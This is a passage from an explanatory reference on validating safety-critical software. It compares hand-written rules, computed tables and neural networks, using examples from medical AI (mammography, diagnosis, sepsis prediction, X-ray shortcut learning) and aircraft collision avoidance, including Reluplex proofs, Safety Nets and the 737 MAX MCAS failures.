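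The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis found 29% more cancers at screening with AI. But patients may not benefit to the same degree. The published rates imply that radiologists found about 80 more cancers at screening with AI (about 340 versus 260), while the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening anyway, though finding them earlier could have spared some women harsher treatment. Others might have grown too slowly to ever cause harm. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell how many cancers were of each kind, or whether fewer women will die.

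The reduction in workload is easier to establish. Radiologists did 44% less reading, with no more false alarms and no unacceptable rise in missed cancers. That may be reason enough for a country with too few radiologists to use the software.

MASAI doesn't show how accurate the network would be alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. It also doesn't show that a less experienced team would do as well. Miranda Gómez notes that the radiologists had moderate to high experience, and that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine.

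### Diagnosis from simulated cases

In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results of a study in *Science* that tested MAI-DxO without a doctor's help. MAI-DxO uses large language models, a type of neural network that works with text. Most medical AI receives all the information about a patient at once. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that MAI-DxO instead simulates a panel of experts that decides what to ask the patient, which examination findings matter and which tests to order. After each result, it revises its hypotheses and chooses the next step.

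Researchers tested MAI-DxO, Microsoft's AI diagnostic system, on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a second set of more typical emergency cases. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the hard cases. Physicians found it in 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they couldn't. On the emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. A version that ordered less expensive tests still reached 81% on the hard cases.

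These large differences can't be due only to the journal's unusual cases, since the system also did much better than the doctors on typical ones. Simulation is useful for this kind of test because doctors and software face the same patients, and researchers can include hundreds of diseases that a single hospital might not see in a decade.

But the physicians were generalists working alone. In practice, they would probably call a specialist for the harder cases, and the study did not test teams of specialists. The journal's cases are also puzzles with a known answer. A system that readily suspects rare diseases would do well on them, but in an ordinary clinic, where most headaches are harmless, it might send many healthy people for tests. The emergency cases are a better guide to this risk, though they are still simulations, in which patients don't forget to mention a medicine or suffer complications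 from an unnecessary biopsy.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. The study would test whether the system can get the facts from real patients, but it would not show whether patients recover more often, and a silent run has the same limit.

NPR's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that another group tested an AI model using information from real patients, and that it outperformed doctors. The researchers called for prospective trials, and none of them thought the result justified replacing doctors. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, thought the model would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

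The Microsoft results are a strong argument against relying on one generalist's unaided diagnosis of a difficult case when a system like MAI-DxO can give a second opinion. They don't show whether MAI-DxO would beat a written score at a task that already has a good one, such as judging the severity of pneumonia.

### Why the type of data matters

The results differ largely because people have done different amounts of work on the data before the model receives it. When a laboratory reports a urea level of 8, chemists have already identified a substance that matters, and a machine has measured it. The number means much the same for every patient, and the risk often rises fairly steadily with it. A short sum can therefore capture most of the useful information in the table, as the pneumonia models' similar results suggest. Hu and colleagues add that medical tables tend to be small, with few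 inputs and many errors, all of which favours logistic regression.

A tumour appears in a mammogram as an arrangement of many pixels, which can be anywhere in the image, at different sizes and against different backgrounds. If the woman stands a centimetre further to the left, the tumour's edge falls on different pixels, so no single pixel has a fixed meaning, and a rule that gave points for brightness at fixed positions would fail. Radiologists learn to recognise the pattern, but they can't write down a procedure precise enough for someone else to apply to raw pixels. A network can learn to recognise it from hundreds of thousands of labelled images.

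Free text causes similar trouble. A rule that adds a point whenever a patient's notes contain the words "chest pain" would also add one for "no chest pain" and for "father had chest pain". Programmers can write exceptions, but doctors will use phrasings that the exceptions don't cover. Language models handle this variety much better.

Signals such as heart tracings can be interpreted with written rules or with a neural network. A ten-second recording at 500 measurements a second contains 5,000 numbers for each lead. Cardiologists' rules use a few intervals and wave heights from the tracing, and they work well for many conditions. When a condition leaves only faint signs across the whole recording, a network may find a pattern that nobody has thought to measure.

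The success of eCART suggests that some tables are a little like recordings because they capture changes over time. A ward patient's pulse and breathing are measured every few hours, and the changes can matter as much as the latest values. As such a table grows longer, experts find it harder to specify in advance which combinations are dangerous, and the potential benefit of a flexible model increases.

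Even with images, experts can often write a good rule for part of the task. For example, a doctor can use a guideline to decide when to repeat the scan of a patient with a 7-millimetre lung nodule, and can check each step. But a radiologist or a network first has to find the nodule and measure it.

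## Aircraft systems: written rules, computed tables and networks

Aircraft collision-avoidance systems work from numbers such as distance and altitude rather than from images, so experts could write rules for the whole task. Airliners have flown with such rules since 1990. As alternatives, engineers have since built a table that a computer calculates from a model of how aircraft encounter each other, and neural networks trained to imitate that table. All three decide whether to tell a pilot to manoeuvre and in which direction.

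### The written rules of TCAS II

Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, whose current form is TCAS II. It is a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second. Each reply contains the aircraft's altitude, and the delay before the reply gives its distance.

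The main rule uses the time left before two aircraft meet. TCAS calculates this by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. Two aircraft six nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots have 30 seconds left. At 12,000 feet, that is the threshold for telling the pilot to climb or descend, provided the aircraft will also be close in height.

TCAS chooses the direction by extending both flight paths in straight lines. Suppose both aircraft are flying level and the other is 200 feet higher. If the pilot takes five seconds to react and then descends at 1,500 feet a minute, the aircraft loses about 625 feet in the remaining 25 seconds, and the two pass 825 feet apart. A climb would cross the other aircraft's altitude and leave a gap of only 425 feet, so TCAS instructs the pilot to descend. If the other aircraft also has TCAS, the two systems coordinate so that one climbs while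 the other descends.

TCAS II is a manual method, even though a computer runs it, because an engineer can repeat its calculations on paper. The engineer can also see where it will go wrong. Suppose an aircraft is 1,500 feet below another, climbing at 3,000 feet a minute, and about to level off 1,000 feet below it, as its crew and the controller intend. TCAS projects the climb forward at the same rate, which puts both aircraft at the same height in 30 seconds, so it raises an unnecessary alert. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, more than 80% of TCAS II alerts occur when the aircraft are intentionally and safely separated.

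Engineers can repair a written rule once they understand how it failed. In 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS had instructed the passenger crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend, but the passenger crew followed a controller's instruction to descend. The next version of TCAS, 7.1, has a better rule for reversing instructions when one crew does the opposite of its instruction.

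Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), however, write in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that the TCAS logic is difficult to modify and does not easily support new sources of information about other aircraft. A person can read each rule, but a change to one threshold can alter how often the other rules apply.

### The computed table of ACAS X

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is the intended successor to TCAS II. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that collision avoidance is hard for any system because noisy sensors leave the aircraft's positions and speeds uncertain, and pilots vary in how they respond.

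The designers of ACAS X built a probabilistic model instead of writing rules. It describes the situations two aircraft can be in, how likely each is to lead to another, and the penalties for a collision or an alert. A computer then works out which action has the lowest expected penalty in each situation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an alert carries a penalty of 20. Another aircraft is climbing towards ours and should level off below us, but there is a 15% chance that it won't.

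- An alert now reduces the risk of collision to 0.1%. The expected cost is 20 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 21.
- If the system waits ten seconds, there is an 85% chance that the other aircraft levels off and the cost is zero. Otherwise the system must give a late alert, which leaves a 4% risk of collision and costs 20 + 0.04 × 1,000 = 60. The expected cost of waiting is 15% of 60, which is 9.

The table entry for this situation is therefore "wait". The penalty for waiting depends on the penalty for a late alert, so the computer fills in the table backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest, calculating each earlier entry from the later ones.

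The entry also depends on a value judgement. Waiting avoids most of the alerts but raises the risk of collision from 0.1% to 0.6%. If the designers had set the penalty for a collision at 10,000, the expected penalty would be 30 for an immediate alert and 63 for waiting, so the entry would change to "alert".

ACAS X has little left to calculate in flight. According to MGHPCC, a computing centre in Massachusetts, the system detects nearby aircraft, estimates their relative position and speed, weighs the drawbacks of the pilot's possible actions and picks the best one. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also give instructions to turn.

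The table falls between a manual method and a trained model. Experts wrote the model and the costs, and a computer calculated the entries from them. A reviewer can check an entry by recalculating it from the entries that follow it, as in the example, but the table has far too many entries to read them all, so the reviewer has to choose which ones to check.

### Simulated collisions and alerts

In simulations where both crews follow their instructions, TCAS II version 7.1 reduces near-collisions to about 1.6% of the number that would happen without it, so a successor can remove little more risk. ACAS Xa was still safer overall in simulations and gave about 60% fewer alerts.

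Changing only the alert threshold in TCAS could not have both improved safety and reduced the number of alerts, because alerting later to reduce their number would leave pilots less time to respond. ACAS X could do both because it accounts for how likely the other aircraft is to level off or turn, which a straight-line projection leaves out.

How much ACAS X improves safety is less certain. A speaker quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation said simulations suggested that it would be 10 to 20 times better than TCAS II at avoiding near-collisions once separation had been lost. But simulated results depend heavily on which encounters researchers include, and at some altitudes TCAS II does slightly better than ACAS X when both aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system.

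The risk estimates also depend on how the simulated pilots behave. When researchers let sensor errors and pilots' reactions vary more, the estimated risk usually rises, and it rises more for ACAS X than for TCAS II. The pilots' behaviour then affects the result much more than the choice of system does. An airline might therefore improve safety more by training crews to follow TCAS promptly than by replacing it, although fewer false alerts could also make crews more willing to respond.

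### Why engineers wanted a network

The main argument for using a neural network here was that it would take up less memory. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the full calculation for ACAS X produces hundreds of gigabytes of data. Engineers reduced the table of turning instructions for ACAS Xu by a factor of about 180, but it still took up more than 2 GB. The paper's example of current aircraft hardware, a flight management computer, has 512 MB of memory. The comparison is rough, because a different unit runs collision avoidance. An airline can't simply add memory, because regulators have approved the hardware as it stands.

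A network can be much smaller than the table because it uses the same weights for every situation. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version with 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous instruction and the time until the aircraft reach the same height. Each network has six hidden layers, totalling 300 units, and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its heading and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five options: carrying on, or turning weakly or strongly to the left or right.

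With 50 units in each hidden layer, a network has 13,000 weights and 305 added constants. At four bytes per number, all 45 networks need about 2.4 MB, which agrees with the paper's figure of less than 3 MB.

This use of networks is unusual because the table gives the intended answer for every situation it lists, so engineers can count the network's errors on those situations exactly. In medicine, developers train a network on past patients and hope that it will be right about new ones. But the aircraft network also accepts situations between those in the table, and engineers had no list of right answers for these.

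### What Reluplex proved

The developers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues thought this was not enough for a network, because a dangerous instruction could lie between any two tested inputs. They wrote a program called Reluplex that can prove that a statement holds for every input in a range.

The blood-pressure network from the start of this reference is small enough to show how such a proof works. Its first unit computes max(0, L − R) and its second computes max(0, R − L). Suppose the left-arm pressure is between 140 and 160 and the right-arm pressure is between 100 and 120. In the network's units of ten, L − R is then between 2 and 6. The first unit is always active, the second is always zero, and the score is sigmoid(1.5(L − R) − 3). Every patient in this range therefore scores at least 0.50, including the many whom nobody has tested.

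If the right-arm pressure could be as high as 150, L − R could be negative, and either unit might be zero, so the proof would have to cover the two cases separately. With 300 units, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

Reluplex avoids most of them. To prove that a network never gives a certain bad instruction, it searches for an input that would produce one. It starts with trial values for all the units, temporarily letting some break the max(0, x) rule, and then corrects the values one at a time. It splits a unit into an active case and an inactive one only after correcting that unit five times. Each split narrows the range of the other units, and after splitting about 10% of them, the program could often settle the rest. If every case leads to a contradiction, no such input exists.

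Katz and colleagues tested ten statements about how the networks behave. They proved one of them for all 42 networks tested: the network would never tell an aircraft to carry on in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Another statement limited the score for carrying on when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. They proved it for 41 networks, which took a total of about four and a half days, and the program ran out of time on the other four.

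One statement that failed was that carrying on should never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and slower. It was false for 35 networks, but the developers judged this acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous instruction. So an expert still has to judge whether a statement describes safe behaviour. In another case, Reluplex found an input for which the network disagreed with the table, confirming a discrepancy also seen in simulations. The developers planned to retrain the network.

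The proofs could also be wrong because Reluplex uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues check for rounding errors but acknowledge that these checks do not guarantee that every result is sound.

### Why the proofs don't scale

In the worst case, every extra unit doubles the number of cases. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly. The shortcuts in Reluplex still make many instances manageable.

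Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, consider exact proofs impractical for networks with more than a few thousand units. They describe a program that calculates exactly how often small changes to the input make a network fail. It took hours on networks the size of those for ACAS Xu and repeatedly failed to finish within 24 hours on slightly larger ones. They favour statistical tests, which came within 1% of the exact answers in under 16 minutes. But they note that critical aircraft functions may fail at most once in a billion hours, so a small error in the estimate could matter a great deal.

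*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are often used for images. Besides network size, images pose the difficulty of specifying which inputs a proof should cover. An engineer can state what a collision avoidance network should do when another aircraft approaches from the left, because "left" is a range of one input, but nobody can write a range of pixel values that covers every picture of a runway. Proofs therefore work best on small networks with meaningful inputs, where experts are also most likely to be able to write a good rule.

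### Correcting the network with a second table

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center avoid the need for a general proof by using a Safety Net, which combines a network with a table of its mistakes. They built two from simplified public versions of ACAS X, one for turning instructions and one for instructions to climb or descend.

The method has four steps:

1. List every combination of inputs on a grid, such as each permitted distance with each permitted direction and heading.
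2. Train networks to reproduce the instruction in the ACAS X table for every combination.
3. Run the trained networks on every combination and store each one they get wrong, with the right instruction, in an exception table.
4. In flight, round the sensor readings to the nearest combination on the grid. If it is in the exception table, use the stored instruction. Otherwise, use the network's.

The networks reproduced 99.65% of the turning instructions and 97.77% of the vertical ones. The exception tables correct the rest, so both systems match the original table at every grid point.

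This agreement comes from the exception table, not from the quality of the network. Christensen and colleagues point out that even a very inaccurate network would do, because the exception table would become longer. If the network got everything wrong, the table would contain every combination and the network would be useless, since it is worth including only if it saves memory.

| Size in MiB (about a million bytes each) | Turning instructions | Vertical instructions |
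|---|---|---|
| Networks | 3.22 | 1.44 |
| Exception table | 1.54 | 221.40 |
| Total for the Safety Net | 4.76 | 222.83 |
| Plain list, one byte per instruction | about 2 | about 35 |

Both Safety Nets would fit into 512 MB. The paper compares them with a table of at least 4 GiB, but that is the size of the table for the real ACAS X, not for these simplified systems. The last row of the table here gives a fairer comparison, which is not in the paper. The turning system has 40 parts with 53,792 grid points each, about 2.2 million in total, and the vertical system has about 36.5 million. Because the Safety Net rounds every reading to a grid point, a list with one byte per point would give exactly the same instructions without a network. The list would take less than half the memory of the first Safety Net and about a sixth of the memory of the second.

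Christensen and colleagues expect that storing the exceptions more compactly would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB. That would be smaller than the list, but engineers could compress the list too, since half a byte is enough to store any one of the nine possible instructions.

Networks would save more memory at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that ACAS Xu would need about 1.2 billion grid points for each of its 40 parts, so a list with one byte per point would take up 48 GB. If the networks still got 99.65% right, and each exception took up the 13 bytes they suggest, the exception tables would need about 2.2 GB. That is much smaller but still too large for a computer with 512 MB. The real system is also more complicated, so the networks might make more mistakes. Christensen and colleagues present their results as a demonstration of the method, not as an estimate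 for a certified product.

### What happens between the grid points

Real aircraft are rarely exactly on a grid point. The turning system's grid has a direction every nine degrees, so rounding can shift the other aircraft's position by up to 4.5 degrees. If the aircraft is 7,000 feet away, that moves its position about 550 feet to the side, more than the 500-foot horizontal limit that defines a near-collision. The correct turn might be left for the rounded position but right for the true one, and the Safety Net would still count as 100% correct.

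The original systems reduce this problem by averaging the scores of neighbouring grid points. A Safety Net can't do this because it stores only the best instruction at each point. Engineers could use a finer grid, but halving the spacing of the turning system's three inputs would produce about eight times as many points.

Christensen and colleagues also describe an earlier type of Safety Net that covered the gaps. Its developers divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used programs such as Reluplex to check whether the network's possible instructions were consistent with the table throughout each box. They added any box for which they could not confirm this to the exceptions. But they checked only one pair of speeds and only aircraft already at the same height.

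The newer systems are also simplified. The turning system assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), while the standard for ACAS Xu covers speeds up to 600 knots. An airliner would usually be flying outside the conditions in which anyone has checked the network.

### What EASA's text requires

Christensen and colleagues overstate EASA's guidelines when they say in their abstract that the guidelines require 100% correct outputs across the whole grid. Under the learning objectives in EASA's 2024 text, developers are to verify that the model meets its own requirements, which can allow some error, as they do for the helicopter weight estimator. Christensen and colleagues are more accurate elsewhere in the paper, where they say that Safety Nets exceed EASA's requirements.

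The developers require perfect agreement because they chose to treat the table as the specification. This is a sensible choice for collision avoidance, where one wrong instruction could be fatal. It also gives stronger evidence than EASA's usual methods, because the developers know that there are no errors on the grid, whereas those methods estimate the error rate from a sample.

Christensen and colleagues used the same data for training and testing, although EASA's rule is to keep test data separate. They argue that the network only has to memorise a finite list, so there are no new cases on which it could fail. This is convincing for the network, because rounding ensures that it never receives an input outside the list. But a developer would still have to persuade EASA to accept an exception, and would need separate evidence that the rounding is safe.

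Perfect agreement would not be enough for approval either, because EASA will at first accept networks only at level C or below. Christensen and colleagues say that a wrong instruction could be catastrophic, so the network would probably belong at level A or B.

### When the table itself is wrong

A Safety Net that matches its table exactly also reproduces any mistakes in the table. Those mistakes would come from the model of encounters, and its assumptions about pilots are an obvious place to look for them.

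Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, explain that earlier versions of the logic assumed pilots respond to every alert in the same predictable way. They warn that the system can be less safe when pilots behave differently, and extend the method to allow for uncertain responses.

In the earlier example with invented figures, the designers calculated a 0.6% risk of collision from waiting because they assumed that the pilot would obey a late alert, which left a 4% risk. If one pilot in five ignores the alert and then has a 40% risk, the average risk after a late alert rises to 11.2%. The overall risk of waiting becomes 1.7%, nearly three times what the designers calculated. Rechecking the table's arithmetic would not reveal this error, because it lies in the assumption about the pilot.

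A network can also be wrong about how pilots respond, but the designers of ACAS X at least wrote their assumption down. A critic can find it, compare it with records of pilots' responses, and ask for a new table. If developers had trained a network directly on recorded flights, its assumptions about pilots would be in its weights, and the critic would have to infer them from its behaviour.

### A readable rule that failed

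The worst recent failure of automation on airliners involved a written rule. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how it handled when the nose was high. In simplified form, the rule was:

*If the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the wing meets the air at too steep an angle, tilt the tail to push the nose down.*

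Any engineer could read this rule, but MCAS took the angle of attack from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. On 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high on Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, MCAS responded to another false reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed and killed 157 people.

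Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted MCAS movement and correct it. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in their 2019 final report that assumptions about how crews would respond had been wrong, even though they were consistent with industry guidelines. The investigators also criticised MCAS for relying on a single sensor and Boeing for leaving the system out of the pilots' manuals.

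A 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board explains why Boeing's tests had not exposed the mistake. Boeing had simulated the unwanted movement of the tail but not the sensor failure that could cause it. A false reading from that sensor also makes the control column shake and triggers warnings about airspeed and altitude. The Lion Air crew therefore had several problems to identify at once, instead of the single one given to the test pilots.

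Boeing had some warning of problems with MCAS. According to a 2020 report by the majority staff of the US House transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS movement in a simulator, rather than the usually assumed four, and called the result catastrophic. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The rule was clear enough for an engineer to notice this possible weakness, but Boeing did not change it.

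The rule had also become more dangerous during development. An early version worked only at high speed, needed a second signal that the aircraft was manoeuvring hard, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to lower speeds, dropped the second signal and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Each change was easy to understand by itself, but together they let one faulty sensor repeatedly push the nose down with much more force.

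Levy and Perl write that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178. The 737 MAX crashes do not contradict this, because the MCAS software did what its requirements specified. Tracing every line of code to a requirement could not have prevented the crashes, because the requirement was unsafe. A neural network would not have helped either if Boeing had trained it on simulations with working sensors and attentive pilots.

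The written rule was easier to repair. The version that the US regulator approved in 2020 compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilot can always overpower it by pulling on the control column. Engineers could write each change as a requirement and test it separately. When Reluplex found an error in one of the collision avoidance networks, the proposed remedy was to retrain the network. Retraining changes the network's weights, so engineers would have to repeat any proofs they had already completed for it.

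## Whether test results hold in service

For networks too large to prove anything about, the main evidence is a test score. That score is useful to a patient or passenger only if the test had enough cases to reveal rare failures and those cases resembled the ones the network is used on.

### What a perfect score supports

Suppose a network finds every cancer in a test set of 300. Its true miss rate may still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. If it misses a share p of all cancers, the chance that it finds n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

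(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for n above 30 to surgeons reporting series of operations without a complication.

If a network finds all 300 cancers in a test, the upper limit on its miss rate is 1%. A network that misses one cancer in 100 would still find all 300 about one time in 20, so the result can't support a claim of a lower miss rate. A single miss would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

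Only cases in which the failure could have occurred count toward n. Testing healthy people can't show whether the network misses cancers, so if 1% of the people screened have cancer, the developers need to screen about 30,000 people to get their 300 cases. The cases must also be independent. Ten scans from each of 30 patients provide much less evidence than one scan from each of 300 patients, and a thousand video frames from one landing count as only one case.

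### A billion hours

Aviation usually aims for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion flight hours without a failure to support that rate. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

The target is not excessive. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that a system that just meets the target has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many such systems.

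In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered an even stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. With 10,000 copies of the system running day and night, engineers would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure. Butler and Finelli then looked for ways to avoid such a long test.

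One way to shorten testing is to run the tests faster than real time. This could work for a system that receives one input a day. If each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected wait would be 1.3 years. But flight controls process ten or more inputs every second, so this would save little time.

Computing is much cheaper now than in 1993, so a company could simulate a million aircraft at once and cover three billion hours in about four months. But the result would be only as good as the simulator. Boeing's simulations of MCAS left out the sensor failure that later caused two crashes, so running more of them would not have tested for it.

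Engineers might also extrapolate a program's failure rate from the faults they have already fixed. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.1% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Later faults take longer to find because they cause failures less often.

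A repair can also introduce a new fault, so Littlewood and Strigini argue that engineers can be confident in a repaired program only after it has run for a long time without failing. This is a particular problem for neural networks because retraining may change every weight.

The third possibility is redundancy. If three teams write separate versions of a program and the aircraft follows the majority, two versions must fail together to cause harm. This would be extremely rare if the versions failed independently. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Butler and Finelli point out that engineers could test such a system for 100 years without seeing a joint failure, even if it fails a thousand times more often than they calculated.

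### What supports confidence instead

Both papers are about software that people write, so any objection based on the billion-hour target applies to that software as well as to neural networks. Littlewood and Strigini note that the target for airliners excluded software faults. The certification guidance they quote set no failure rate for software because no method of estimating one was reliable enough.

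They also show that, without other evidence, a record of success proves little. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is only 50%. The same kind of calculation applies to a company's methods. If all eight of its previous systems met their targets, the chance that the ninth will is (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%, which is far too low for a flight control system.

Engineers who accept written software at these levels therefore rely on reasons to expect it to work in cases they haven't tested. Littlewood and Strigini list simple designs, small changes to proven designs, separate subsystems for safety functions, and mathematical proof. The simple program that adds up a helicopter's weight, for example, performs the same few additions for every flight, so an engineer who has read it has good reason to trust it with a combination of fuel and passengers that nobody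 has tried. But none of these reasons produces a failure rate, and a proof covers only a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

Engineers can prove properties of small networks, or check every point on a grid as the Safety Net's developers did. For larger networks, a more promising approach is to require less reliability from the network. Under guidance for British nuclear plants in the early 1990s, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the rest of the plant had to provide the remaining protection. Engineers could feasibly support that figure by testing the software on about 30,000 demands without a failure. A landing network's backup should use different sensors, since fog that obscures one camera's view will probably obscure another's.

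Medicine can rely more on testing, because its targets are usually less strict. A miss rate of 1% would be excellent for many diagnoses, and a large hospital group can collect 300 cases. But the rule of three applies only if the test cases and future cases come from the same population. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use, and testing on more cases from the old population does not protect against it.

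### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a severe reaction to an infection, damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, sells a model that repeatedly estimates each patient's risk of sepsis.

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, was a penalised logistic regression, not a neural network. It used a weighted sum, and its training discouraged large weights. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters, and that researchers were concerned it was opaque because it was proprietary. A person could have followed the arithmetic if Epic had published it.

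Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a widely used sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert threshold the team studied, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of the stays with alerts involved sepsis.

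| Evaluation | AUC |
|---|---|
| Version 1, Epic's own figures | 0.76–0.83 |
| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | 0.63 |
| Version 1, four health systems, 2023–25 | 0.65–0.84 |
| Version 2, the same four systems | 0.82–0.92 |

Part of the gap between the first two rows comes from different measures of success. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted.

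In a later study of 77,000 patients, the model's accuracy depended heavily on when it made its predictions. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports an AUC of 0.87 for predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 for those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, little better than guessing, for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Doctors order that test when they suspect a serious infection. The researchers think the model was partly detecting the doctors' own suspicions, which makes its predictions less useful to them.

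The Epic sepsis model also did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in outside evaluations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital that relied on Epic's figures when it installed the model could not know where in that range its own result would fall.

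### The second version

Epic released a replacement in 2022. It adds up many small decision trees, as eCART does, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had tuned the new model this way. The new version beat the old one at every site. When the team counted only predictions made before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC was only about 0.02 lower.

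The alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases still differed between sites. It was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases if it had copied Emory's threshold. Depending on the site, between 13% and 26% of the patients who triggered an alert at these thresholds had sepsis.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently on 198,494 visits to a Massachusetts hospital group. Its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUC was only 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. Two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis.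 The model can easily rank a patient with a sprained ankle below one with sepsis, and including many such pairs raises the overall AUC.

A similar effect may explain some of the variation in AUC between Wong and colleagues' four sites. At the site with the highest AUC, half the visits lasted about five hours or less. A ward doctor should therefore look for the figure for ward patients.

The two studies disagree about how much the new version still depends on doctors' suspicions. Dutta and colleagues found that its AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 before the first order for lactate, another blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Wong and colleagues found a drop of no more than 0.02 for the same test. The Massachusetts team saw no decline over time, but its study lasted less than six months.

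### The hospital in the X-ray

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a sign that accompanies a disease in the training data but is not part of the disease. The sepsis model's apparent use of doctors' orders is an example. Networks that read images are especially prone to shortcut learning because an image contains many details that nobody chose as inputs.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two US institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those institutions, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana.

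The researchers suspected that the network was recognising the hospital. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of those from the NIH, so knowing where an X-ray came from was a strong clue. They checked this in several ways:

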